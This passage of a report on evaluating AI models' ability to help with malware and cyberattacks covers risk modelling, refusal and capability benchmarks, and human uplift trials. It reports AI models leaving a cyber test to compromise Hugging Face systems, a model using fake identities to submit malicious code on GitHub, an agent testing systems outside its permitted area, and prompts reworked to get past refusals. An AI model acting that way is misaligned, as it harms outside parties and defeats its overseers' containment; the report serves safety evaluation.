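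Multiplying the chances in the invented example is correct only if success at each stage is independent of success at the others. In practice, people who are good at one stage tend to be good at others.

The same averages of 0.2 and 0.05 could arise if 20 of the 100 attempts came from skilled attackers, whose malware always works and who reach the target a quarter of the time. The other 80 would come from novices, who never produce working malware or reach the target. Five attempts would then reach the target with working malware, and half of those would do severe damage. The result would be 2.5 severe events, five times as many as multiplying the averages gave. Giving everyone perfect malware would add no events, because the skilled attackers already have it and the novices still couldn't reach the target. An assessor who used only the averages would underestimate the existing danger and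 overestimate the effect of the model.

An AI model can also affect several stages at once. Halstead and Righetti point out that writing exploits and writing worms may both depend on general coding ability, so a model that is good at one is likely to be good at the other. Suppose the same model raises the chance of working malware to 0.8 and the chance of reaching the target from 0.05 to 0.15. The total becomes 6 events in 100 attempts, well above the 2.5 that looked like the maximum.

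Better malware may also do more damage once it reaches its targets. Halstead and Righetti estimate that with fairly modest changes to the code, such as removing WannaCry's off switch, worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. A model that caught a mistake like leaving in the off switch would raise both the first and last numbers in the chain.

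Defenders can lower the total. If they used the same model to cut the chance of reaching the target to 0.01, the result would be 0.4 events, slightly fewer than before the model existed. For worms, Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to gain more than defenders for the first two weeks to three months after a release, because AI can speed up writing security updates more easily than it can get people to install them. They consider the longer-term effect unclear.

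Testers running a malware trial should report results separately for each skill level. It would also help to give the same participants, using the same model, a task from a neighbouring stage of an attack, such as getting a harmless test program into a simulated network. If the people who succeed with the malware also succeed at this task, multiplying the average success rates for the two tasks will understate the risk.

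### Thresholds made from linked probabilities

A Bayesian network is a way of keeping track of such dependencies. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the chances of another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks to set cyber thresholds. In the invented example, the attacker's skill $s$ would be a node with arrows to the other three, and the chance of severe harm would be

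$$P(H) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(W \mid s)\,P(R \mid W, s)\,P(D \mid W, R, s)$$

where $W$ means that the malware works, $R$ that it reaches the target and $D$ that it does severe damage. The formula works out the whole chain separately for each skill level and only then adds up the results, which avoids the mistake of multiplying averages.

The network also shows how to update an estimate of harm after a test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model raises the probability of working malware from 0.2 to 0.8, and a 70% chance that it changes nothing. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected number of severe events from 100 attempts is 0.95. Then a trial comes out positive, a result that is 80% likely if the model helps and 20% likely if it doesn't. The assessor's belief that the model helps should rise to 63%, and the expected number of events to about 1.4. These numbers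 are also invented, but they show how a test result can change an estimate of harm without settling whether the model helps.

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object to thresholds that depend only on capability benchmarks, because the same ability may pose a manageable risk in one setting and an intolerable one in another, depending on the defences and the attackers. They also criticise fixed cut-offs, under which a model counts as safe just below a certain level of ability and risky just above it. They complain, too, that companies concentrate on dramatic new abilities, such as breaking into a fully protected company network without human help, and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary attacks. Malware help could easily be one of those improvements.

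They are right about benchmarks, since a score doesn't show who will attack or what other obstacles those attackers face. Their objection to cut-offs is weaker. A company must eventually decide whether to add safeguards, so it will need a cut-off, even if it applies to an estimate of harm instead of a test score.

A few companies have put numbers in their thresholds. Magic, which develops AI for writing software, includes a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure. Making weaponisation free would cut total costs by only about a third, based on Rodriguez and colleagues' average figures, so a model would have to help with several other phases to reach Magic's threshold. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and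 colleagues could not find out why.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building a network from existing data, expert judgement and the results of benchmarks and red-teaming (attempts by testers to misuse a model). Their worked example is phishing, so someone assessing malware help would have to build a new network and find numbers for it. Some of those numbers would be little better than guesses. For example, Halstead and Righetti put criminal groups' willingness to launch a worm at 4%, while superforecasters put it at 90%, and choosing one figure over the other changes the estimated risk from those groups more than twentyfold. A network makes such a disagreement easy to see but can't resolve it.

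Adding detail to a risk model can make its estimates worse. Halstead and Righetti cite research suggesting that when data are scarce, simple forecasting models usually do as well as complex ones or better. Each extra parameter can compound errors and adds another choice that outsiders will find hard to check. Jackson and colleagues want to break thresholds into many measurable pieces, but for malware help, current evidence probably supports only a small network, with a few attacker types, the chance that each can build the malware, the chance that each can get it to a target, and a wide range for the damage.

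Even a good estimate of harm doesn't settle how much harm is too much. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of $1 billion in economic damage, while OpenAI's current framework tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. An attack like NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would pass the first threshold but fall well short of the second.

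## Testing the model on its own

Estimating harm stage by stage requires numbers, and the easiest way to get some of them is to test the AI model without a human attacker. Testers can measure willingness, which is how often the model agrees to malicious requests, or ability, which is whether its output would work. A company needs to know both before a release, but only ability bears directly on whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

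### Why refusals don't show ability

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical work have to apply for Mythos. The two versions could therefore have very different refusal rates on the same cyber requests, even though their underlying abilities are the same.

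The difference matters when safeguards fail. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of malicious requests, and a share $q$ of the programs it does write would work. The share of requests that produce working malware is

$$(1-r)\,q$$

In an invented example, Model A refuses 99% of requests, and 90% of the programs it writes work. Model B refuses 40% of requests, and 10% of its programs work. Out of 100 requests, A produces about one working program and B produces six, so A looks safer. But if someone steals both models and removes their safeguards, the same 100 requests yield 90 working programs from A and only ten from B. A refusal test can't detect this difference because it measures $r$ but not $q$.

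Testers turn the safeguards off during ability tests to find out what the model could do if those safeguards failed. With them on, every refusal would also count as a failed attempt, and a model that often refuses would seem less capable than it is. Some developers disable only the filters that screen requests and answers, while others test a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. If the model still has that training, its score may be too low, so a test report should specify which safeguards were off.

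Willingness tests make sense only on the version users will get, with its safeguards on. Some ability tests are worth repeating on that version too, because a user who is refused can try again. If a model refuses 99% of the time and its answers are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Repeated attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so the true chance could be much lower, but the refusal rate per request still doesn't measure safety against someone who keeps trying.

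A refusal rate can also leave out what users get instead of the blocked answer. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Opus 4.8 is far weaker than the Mythos models at writing exploits, so users whose requests Fable blocks get much less help with exploits. How much help with malware they lose is harder to judge, because it depends on how good Opus 4.8 is at ordinary programming and on what it refuses itself.

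Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Anthropic's own products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the additional requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless. To confirm this, someone would need to know what share of malicious requests each version let through, not just how many requests it blocked.

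### Refusal tests since 2023

Meta's CyberSecEval, released in December 2023, was one of the first public tests of whether AI models would help with cyberattacks. It had 1,000 prompts, 100 in each of ten categories that Meta took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The categories included gaining wider permissions, moving between machines and stealing data. No category covered malware itself, though malware does many of these things. Meta tried the prompts on seven models from its own Llama 2 and Code Llama families and from OpenAI.

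The best-known result from that first edition is that more capable models are more likely to suggest insecure code. It came from a separate part of the test, which covers mistakes in ordinary programming and doesn't measure whether a model will help an attacker. Meta's later editions added a measure of how often models refuse harmless requests that look malicious. They also added a simulated ransomware attack by an autonomous agent, which is closer to a test of ability.

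CyberSecEval is one of thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts reviewed in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026). The collections date from 2023 to 2025 and range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates are not meaningfully comparable across collections, even when they have the same name.

RMCBench, a collection of prompts, shows how the mix of prompts affects the overall refusal rate. Eleven models refused 40.4% of its plain-language requests but only 11.5% of those that supplied existing code for the model to work on. The overall refusal rate was 28.7%, which implies that about 60% of the prompts were in plain language. If that share had been 90%, the same refusal rates for each type of prompt would have produced an overall rate of about 37%.

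Another collection, MalwareBench, has 320 malware requests and eleven reworked versions of each, intended to get past refusals. Across 29 models, the average refusal rate was 60.9% for the plain requests and 39.9% for the reworked ones. The prompts in Innoc2Scam-bench sound like innocent requests from a software developer. A model that answers one with code containing a link to a scam site has produced something harmful, but the test doesn't measure its willingness to do harm.

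Some collections also mix requests for information with requests for code. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished comparison of thirteen coding models, which almost always refused to explain harmful topics but refused to write the matching code much less often. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. An assessor concerned with malware should care mainly about requests for code, and a combined refusal rate could make a model look much more cautious than it is.

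The labels are a further weakness. Someone, or more often another AI model, has to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal, and partial answers are hard to classify. Researchers normally check such labels by having several judges assess the same answers and reporting how far their agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $A_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two judges each label 90% of answers as refusals, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a $\kappa$ of only 0.44. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections came with such a statistic for its refusal labels.

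MalwareBench compared three AI judges with human experts on 300 answers. GPT-4o, the best of the three, matched the experts about 80% of the time on a scale that included the quality of the malicious code. An error rate of about one in five makes it hard to tell a model that refuses 55% of requests from one that refuses 60%.

The requests are also too small to test whether a model would help with complex malware. At least ten of the thirteen collections rely on single requests for code, and a short program that records keystrokes is much simpler than a project that takes skilled developers months. Young and Moody also found little coverage of attacks through software suppliers, which is how NotPetya reached its first victims. A model could refuse almost all of these requests and still help build a large malicious project one component at a time, where no single component looks alarming.

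A few of the collections check the code as well as whether the model refuses. RedCode has 160 requests for harmful software, and its scoring uses VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. More capable models such as GPT-4 produced more sophisticated and effective harmful software. But code gets credit when scanners recognise it as malicious, so a novel program that no scanner recognised could score worse than a copy of an old one.

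JAWS-Bench checks in four stages whether the model complied, whether the code would carry out the attack, whether its syntax is correct and whether it runs. Seven models working as coding agents accepted an average of 61% of plain written requests, and 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. If both figures are shares of all requests, about 44% of the accepted ones produced running code. The 44% is an imperfect estimate of ability because models may accept easier requests more often. Still, counting every accepted request as working malware would overstate how often the models produced it.

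### DeepMind's fifty tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a benchmark of 50 capture-the-flag tasks, which is unusual because part of it directly concerns malware development. Capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained security exercises with a checkable answer, here a hidden piece of text called a flag. The testers gave the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools. The model then had 30 turns to find the flag, with one command per turn.

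In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It solved both basic checks, 4 of 8 easy tasks, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. They also published success rates for four groups of skills, but not the number of tasks in each group. If every task belongs to exactly one group, only one set of counts fits both these rates and the overall totals.

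| Skill | Published success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information about targets | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Malware development here includes writing programs to attack networks and building malware that serves as infrastructure for an operation. The model succeeded at three of ten tasks, which are too few tasks to estimate its success rate precisely. If they are a random sample of such work, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The model did better at malware development than at exploiting flaws, but the evidence for that difference is also weak. If it were equally good at both, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in seven.

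Even a perfect score would not measure the main thing that makes malware complex, which is working reliably on unfamiliar machines. A flag shows that something worked in one environment. At 95% confidence, one success on one machine rules out only a reliability below 5%, while 50 successes on 50 varied machines would rule out anything below 94%. Thirty commands are also far less work than the months that skilled teams have spent on complex malware.

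Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably concluded from their results that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. The model often made simple syntax errors, which are especially damaging in tasks with many steps, and it tended to fall back on generic strategies or try minor variations of approaches that had already failed. But the model dates from early 2025, and its weaknesses are no reason to feel reassured about its successors.

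To track how much a model saves attackers, the framework also recommends comparing the model's time on a task with a human's, or checking whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The Gemini scores are success rates, so estimating savings from them still requires judging how long a person would have taken and how much of the work the model would leave undone.

### Anthropic's cyber tests in 2026

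Developers usually report test results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists five tests of cyber capability, as well as tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also reported a test called CVE Rediscovery, named after the CVE numbers that identify published software flaws.

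| Test | What the model has to do | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Develop exploits | Exploit writing |
| ExploitGym | Develop exploits as an AI agent | Exploit writing |
| Firefox 147 | Write exploits for flaws in one version of the browser | Exploit writing |
| OSS-Fuzz | Look for flaws in open-source software | Mainly finding flaws |
| CVE Rediscovery | Find 1,829 published flaws again | Finding flaws |
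| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out an operation with several stages | Running an attack |
| UK institute's cyber ranges | Attack a simulated network | Running an attack |

None of the seven tests measures how well a model builds malware. ExploitGym, for example, a large benchmark from a collaboration led by the University of California, Berkeley, tests AI agents' ability to develop exploits, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). An agent may well write malicious code while working through a cyber range, but it is scored on how far it gets, and it may get there with standard tools.

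The models have improved steadily and sometimes rapidly. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. By September Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, and it substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the internal tests in its system card. In November Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled.

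These tests give an assessor applying Anthropic's old clause on cyber operations a lot of evidence on exploits and some on intrusions, but the assessor would have to infer the answer on complex malware.

### Inferring malware ability from other tests

A high exploit score is good evidence that a model can also write malware. Exploits demand very precise programming, and Halstead and Righetti judged that the exploit was much harder than the other parts of past destructive worms. A model that regularly writes exploits can probably do most of the rest. Both abilities also seem to have a common source, since Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model not specifically trained for cyber tasks and thinks its cyber skills probably come from general improvement.

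A low exploit score is much weaker evidence that a model *can't* write malware. Even closely related skills don't always improve together. Opus 5 got better at finding flaws but stayed well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. And writing malware is less similar to writing exploits than finding flaws is. Much malware is ordinary software put to a harmful use, which is why Calleja and colleagues could estimate its cost with a method made for ordinary software projects. A model's record on long programming projects may therefore be a better guide to its malware ability than its exploit score.

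Exploit tests could miss a dangerous model. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at writing exploits would look harmless on ExploitGym, yet it might help a criminal group write ransomware that runs reliably on thousands of different machines. The opposite case, in which a model writes superb exploits but can't write the rest of the malware, seems much less likely, though it could happen if a developer trained a model narrowly on exploits.

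Cyber ranges test whether a model can plan, recover from mistakes and get from one machine to the next. If an agent completes a realistic attack with standard tools, that is direct evidence that the model meets the Frontier Model Forum's threshold on automated attacks, and whether it can also write malware matters less for that threshold. But the result doesn't show whether a novice could use the model to produce reliable malware, which has to be measured in trials with human participants.

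Exploit and range tests don't measure whether a program works reliably on unfamiliar machines or stays within its intended limits, as NotPetya failed to do. Testers could measure reliability by having the model build a harmless program with engineering demands similar to those of complex malware, without access to the machines it will run on. They could then count how many of 50 varied machines the program works on. The result would be better evidence of the model's ability to build complex malware than a few more points on an exploit benchmark.

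### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Exploit benchmarks saturated quickly. When Anthropic first tested Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure its abilities, so the company had it look for new zero-days and write exploits for them. The results of such demonstrations are difficult to compare across models. Within about a month of Anthropic's results, academics produced two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

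Mythos Preview's large improvement on general benchmarks was clear at once, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". In cybersecurity, however, some observers thought the model was overhyped, partly because it seemed little better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that many of the benchmarks in those early comparisons were close to saturated. Newer benchmarks showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

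CVE Rediscovery may be approaching the same problem. Mythos 5.2 scored only about 10% higher than Opus 5.5, but it missed 44% fewer flaws (about 190 of the 1,829, compared with about 342). The number of misses may matter more to an attacker who needs a flaw that defenders' tools have overlooked.

Reports from users suggest that benchmark scores near the maximum can understate progress. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws in the browser, though he didn't directly address malware. An unnamed security firm reported that every other leading model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Both reports come from Anthropic's customers or partners, and neither makes a comparison with Opus 5.5, so they can't be compared directly with the benchmark results.

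Malware tests should include tasks that current models fail. If a model completes every task, the testers have only a lower bound on its ability. They should report the result as a lower bound, particularly if the company will use it to argue that the model is still below a threshold.

### Remembered answers

Contamination is the opposite problem: a model's score is too high because it has already seen a test's tasks or solutions in its training data and can recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, found this when it tested how securely Fable 5.2 writes code. The company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the original developers' fix from training, according to *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

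In any test that uses published flaws, including CVE Rediscovery, the model may already have read a description of the flaw or its fix. Testers can reduce this problem by using only flaws published after the model's training data ends, or by checking answers for signs of recall, as Endor Labs did. DeepMind used unpublished tasks made by Pattern Labs, but outsiders can't examine those tasks to see whether they measure malware development.

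Even when testers know that a model has reproduced malware from memory, the result is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found more than 6,000 malicious programs on GitHub, so a model may have memorized many of them, at least roughly. A reproduced program may work and do as much harm as a new one, but the uplift is small because the user could have downloaded the same program. A test report should therefore separate copies from new work rather than discard them or give them full credit.

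Contamination also affects refusal tests, where it makes the model look safer than it is. Most of the thirteen collections are public, so a developer can train a model to refuse those particular prompts. The model may then do very well on the test and much worse on similar requests it hasn't seen. One collection, MOCHA, includes a separate set of prompts for training models to refuse. Its creators found that this training also improved refusals on other tests, by up to 32.4%, so the benefit can extend beyond memorised prompts. An assessor should still ask for results on private prompts as well.

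### Tools and defenders

An AI model's score depends heavily on the software around it, which may let it run commands, keep notes, check its work and try again. In tests with JAWS-Bench, attacks were about 1.6 times as likely to succeed when the model was put into a coding agent as when it was given the prompts alone. A difference that large could reverse the ranking of two models if one has better tools.

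DeepMind sensibly tested Gemini with both its own agent software and the software supplied by Pattern Labs, but it kept the limit of 30 commands. A real attacker can give a model thousands of turns and run it many times, keeping only the attempt that works. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task, and attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of completing it at least once in 20 attempts. For a malware test, testers should publish the tools, the number of attempts and the budget along with the score, and then raise the budget. If the score is still rising, the test hasn't found the model's limit.

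Tests without defenders can instead overstate the model's ability. In many capture-the-flag tasks nobody is watching, there is a single target, and a clumsy attack has no consequences for the model. On a company's network the same attack might set off an alarm and lead someone to disconnect the machine. DeepMind's benchmark avoids part of this problem because some of its tasks require the model to escape detection by security software. The model's relatively high score of 40% on operational security is a reason not to assume that defenders would stop it, though software in a test environment is easier to evade than a team of people who can investigate and respond.

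Testing a model with poor tools makes its score too low, and testing it without defenders makes the score too high, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Poor tools are the bigger concern when the test is meant to show whether a model can write a reliable program. The lack of defenders matters more when someone uses the result to predict how much damage the program would do.

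### When a test reaches real systems

These tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a cyber test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Separately, that month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

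These incidents are evidence of ability as well as failures of containment. No benchmark can fully imitate a real company's systems, such as Hugging Face's. But it is hard to calculate a success rate from accidents, because nobody planned the attempts or knows how many similar ones failed. The incidents also expose a gap in refusal tests, which measure how a model responds to malicious requests, but these models harmed outsiders while working on a task that testers had given them for legitimate reasons.

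In September, after the disclosures, Anthropic changed its overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty following incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The danger is greater when the test produces malware, because a program that spreads by itself could keep doing damage after the testers shut the model down. Testers can reduce that danger by using harmless stand-in programs and networks with no internet connection. But a model without internet access can't look up documentation or download the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. Isolation is still worthwhile for self-spreading malware, and testers can make up for some of the lost access by putting the documentation and tools inside the closed network before the test begins.

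## Testing how much people gain from the model

A controlled trial directly measures uplift, meaning how much people gain from using the model. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and the same amount of time, and compare the results. With other methods, researchers have to guess at least one side of the comparison. Automated benchmarks show what a model can do but involve no human users, and an expert who watches a novice succeed with the model can't see how that novice would have done without it.

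Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. In a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge completed one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Nobody assigned those teams at random, so the AI-assisted teams may have been better to begin with. Random assignment tends to spread skill and motivation evenly between groups, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance alone might produce.

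### Choosing the people and the comparison

Participants should resemble the attacker the threshold is about, and they need a reason to try hard, because a volunteer may give up sooner than a criminal who expects to be paid. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance.

The comparison group should have whatever an attacker without the model would have, such as search engines, documentation and public code. If researchers take these away, the model will look more useful than it is. If the comparison group uses AI, the model will look less useful than it is. This is harder to prevent, because search engines now include AI answers and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 30% to 48%, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses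 it and benefits just as much. That group's success rate rises to 33.6%, and the measured gain shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14.4.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing the AI on its own, to find out whether the person contributes anything. Their main measure of uplift is a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

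If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, $U$ is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, that warning could easily be false. If 2% of novices can do a task unaided, there is a 45% chance that nobody in a comparison group of 40 will succeed.

### Meta's trial in 2024

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial on hacking with 62 of the company's employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each participant spent an hour on a simulated attack without an AI model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chatbot.

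With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and were slightly faster. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole attack in either hour.

The trial's main weakness is that every participant worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. Participants may have done better in the second hour because of what they had learned in the first, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. If half of them had used the model first, the researchers could have separated its effect from the effect of practice. Wan and colleagues also mention errors that could have made the model look less helpful, such as participants running late for meetings or waiting politely for the chatbot to finish a long answer. The trial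 is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a 2024 chatbot and people can now use newer ones.

### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a policy research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Those with access used the models as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

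The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. RAND combined them into three complete attack chains and gave participants eight hours. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most estimates of AI's effect on chain completion were not statistically significant.

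Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue rather than making them better at every stage. If so, a model could increase the number of people who attempt attacks without helping them much with the hardest stages.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though again these differences were not statistically significant. Comparing only people who finished also means that the comparison is no longer fully randomized. If AI helps some slower participants finish, their times count toward the AI group's average, while similar people in the comparison group don't finish and are left out. The model's real effect on speed could then be larger than these figures.

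Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups, so about one in five AI users had to spend a fair amount of time on refusals. The refusals make the trial a more realistic test of the products people could buy in 2025, but they also mean the results probably understate how much the same models would have helped with their safeguards off.

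### What "not significant" leaves open

RAND's summary gives the 18-point gain without a confidence interval, but it is possible to estimate how wide one might be. Dividing 157 people evenly between two skill levels and two conditions would put about 40 in each group. Suppose 30% of the novices without AI succeed and 48% of those with it. The 30% is invented, but the difference matches RAND's. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

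$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{40}} \approx 0.107$$

The trial's best estimate is an uplift of 18 points, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about minus 3 to plus 39 points. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant. But it also includes 30 points, which would double the success rate. The trial is therefore consistent with either a useless model or a very dangerous one, and it is wrong to summarise the result as "no uplift".

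Statistical power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. For a rise in success from 30% to 48%, the power here is slightly under 40%, so most trials of this size would show no significant uplift even if the model truly had that effect.

The claim that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. Under the same assumptions, the difference between the two gains is 13 points, give or take about 30. Other studies do suggest that novices gain more. In Meta's trial, only the non-experts seemed to benefit. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026), 24 experts and 24 novices tried to work out what unfamiliar programs did. AI doubled the novices' rate of understanding but barely helped the experts.

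A trial of the two harder chains can't detect a small increase in success if nearly everyone fails. If none of 40 people completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Small increases can matter, since Halstead and Righetti's survey put the number of hobbyist hackers at about a million, and 1% of them would be 10,000 people. Researchers can learn more from a hard task by scoring each stage separately, as both Meta and RAND did.

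Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a safety trial should be more worried about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They want 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give $U \geq 5$ as an example. The number of people this takes depends heavily on how many succeed without the model:

| Success without the model | Success with it | $U$ | People needed in each group |
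|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 | about 30 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | about 470 |
| 30% | 48% | 1.6 | about 185 |

A trial designed for the last row would need about 370 people at a single skill level, more than twice as many as RAND had in total. The table also shows that a fixed ratio makes a poor threshold, because if 30% of people succeed unaided, even a model that made everyone succeed would have a $U$ of only 3.3.

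Researchers disagree about how strict the significance level should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05 that Vaccaro and colleagues accept. In the example above, the stricter level would cut the power from just under 40% to about 13%. This makes it a bad rule for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because dangerous effects become easier to miss, though it might be sensible for scientific claims that others will build on. Both groups want researchers to report the size of the effect with an interval, which is more useful to an assessor than "significant" or "not significant".

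A company that wants to show that uplift is small needs a different test, called an equivalence test, which Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The company should state in advance the largest gain it would tolerate, say 10 percentage points, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. The example fails this test because its interval reaches 39 points.

People can learn a lot from a trial even if its result isn't statistically significant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But when the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. One of the people who ran the trial explained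 in a post published by METR (2026) that it surprised most domain experts and superforecasters, and that several of them lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave researchers a baseline for what novices could do, which had been a major point of disagreement.

### How agents changed the picture

RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026 and superseded it with a new test four weeks later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands by itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

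No novices took part in this follow-up, so it isn't a controlled trial. But the user had so little to do that most people who can install the software could probably get the same result. If so, their success rate on the harder chains would have risen from almost zero to nearly 100% between the AI models of August 2025 and those of April 2026. RAND also switched from a chatbot to an agent when it changed models, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress an earlier model had made on the same target, so at least one run may have been easier than the original challenge.

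A more recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did give people agents to use in penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a network with its owner's permission. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model they chose partly because it rarely refused authorised work. The other person could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as possible in identical copies of a network.

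| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Got results inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | no |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | yes |

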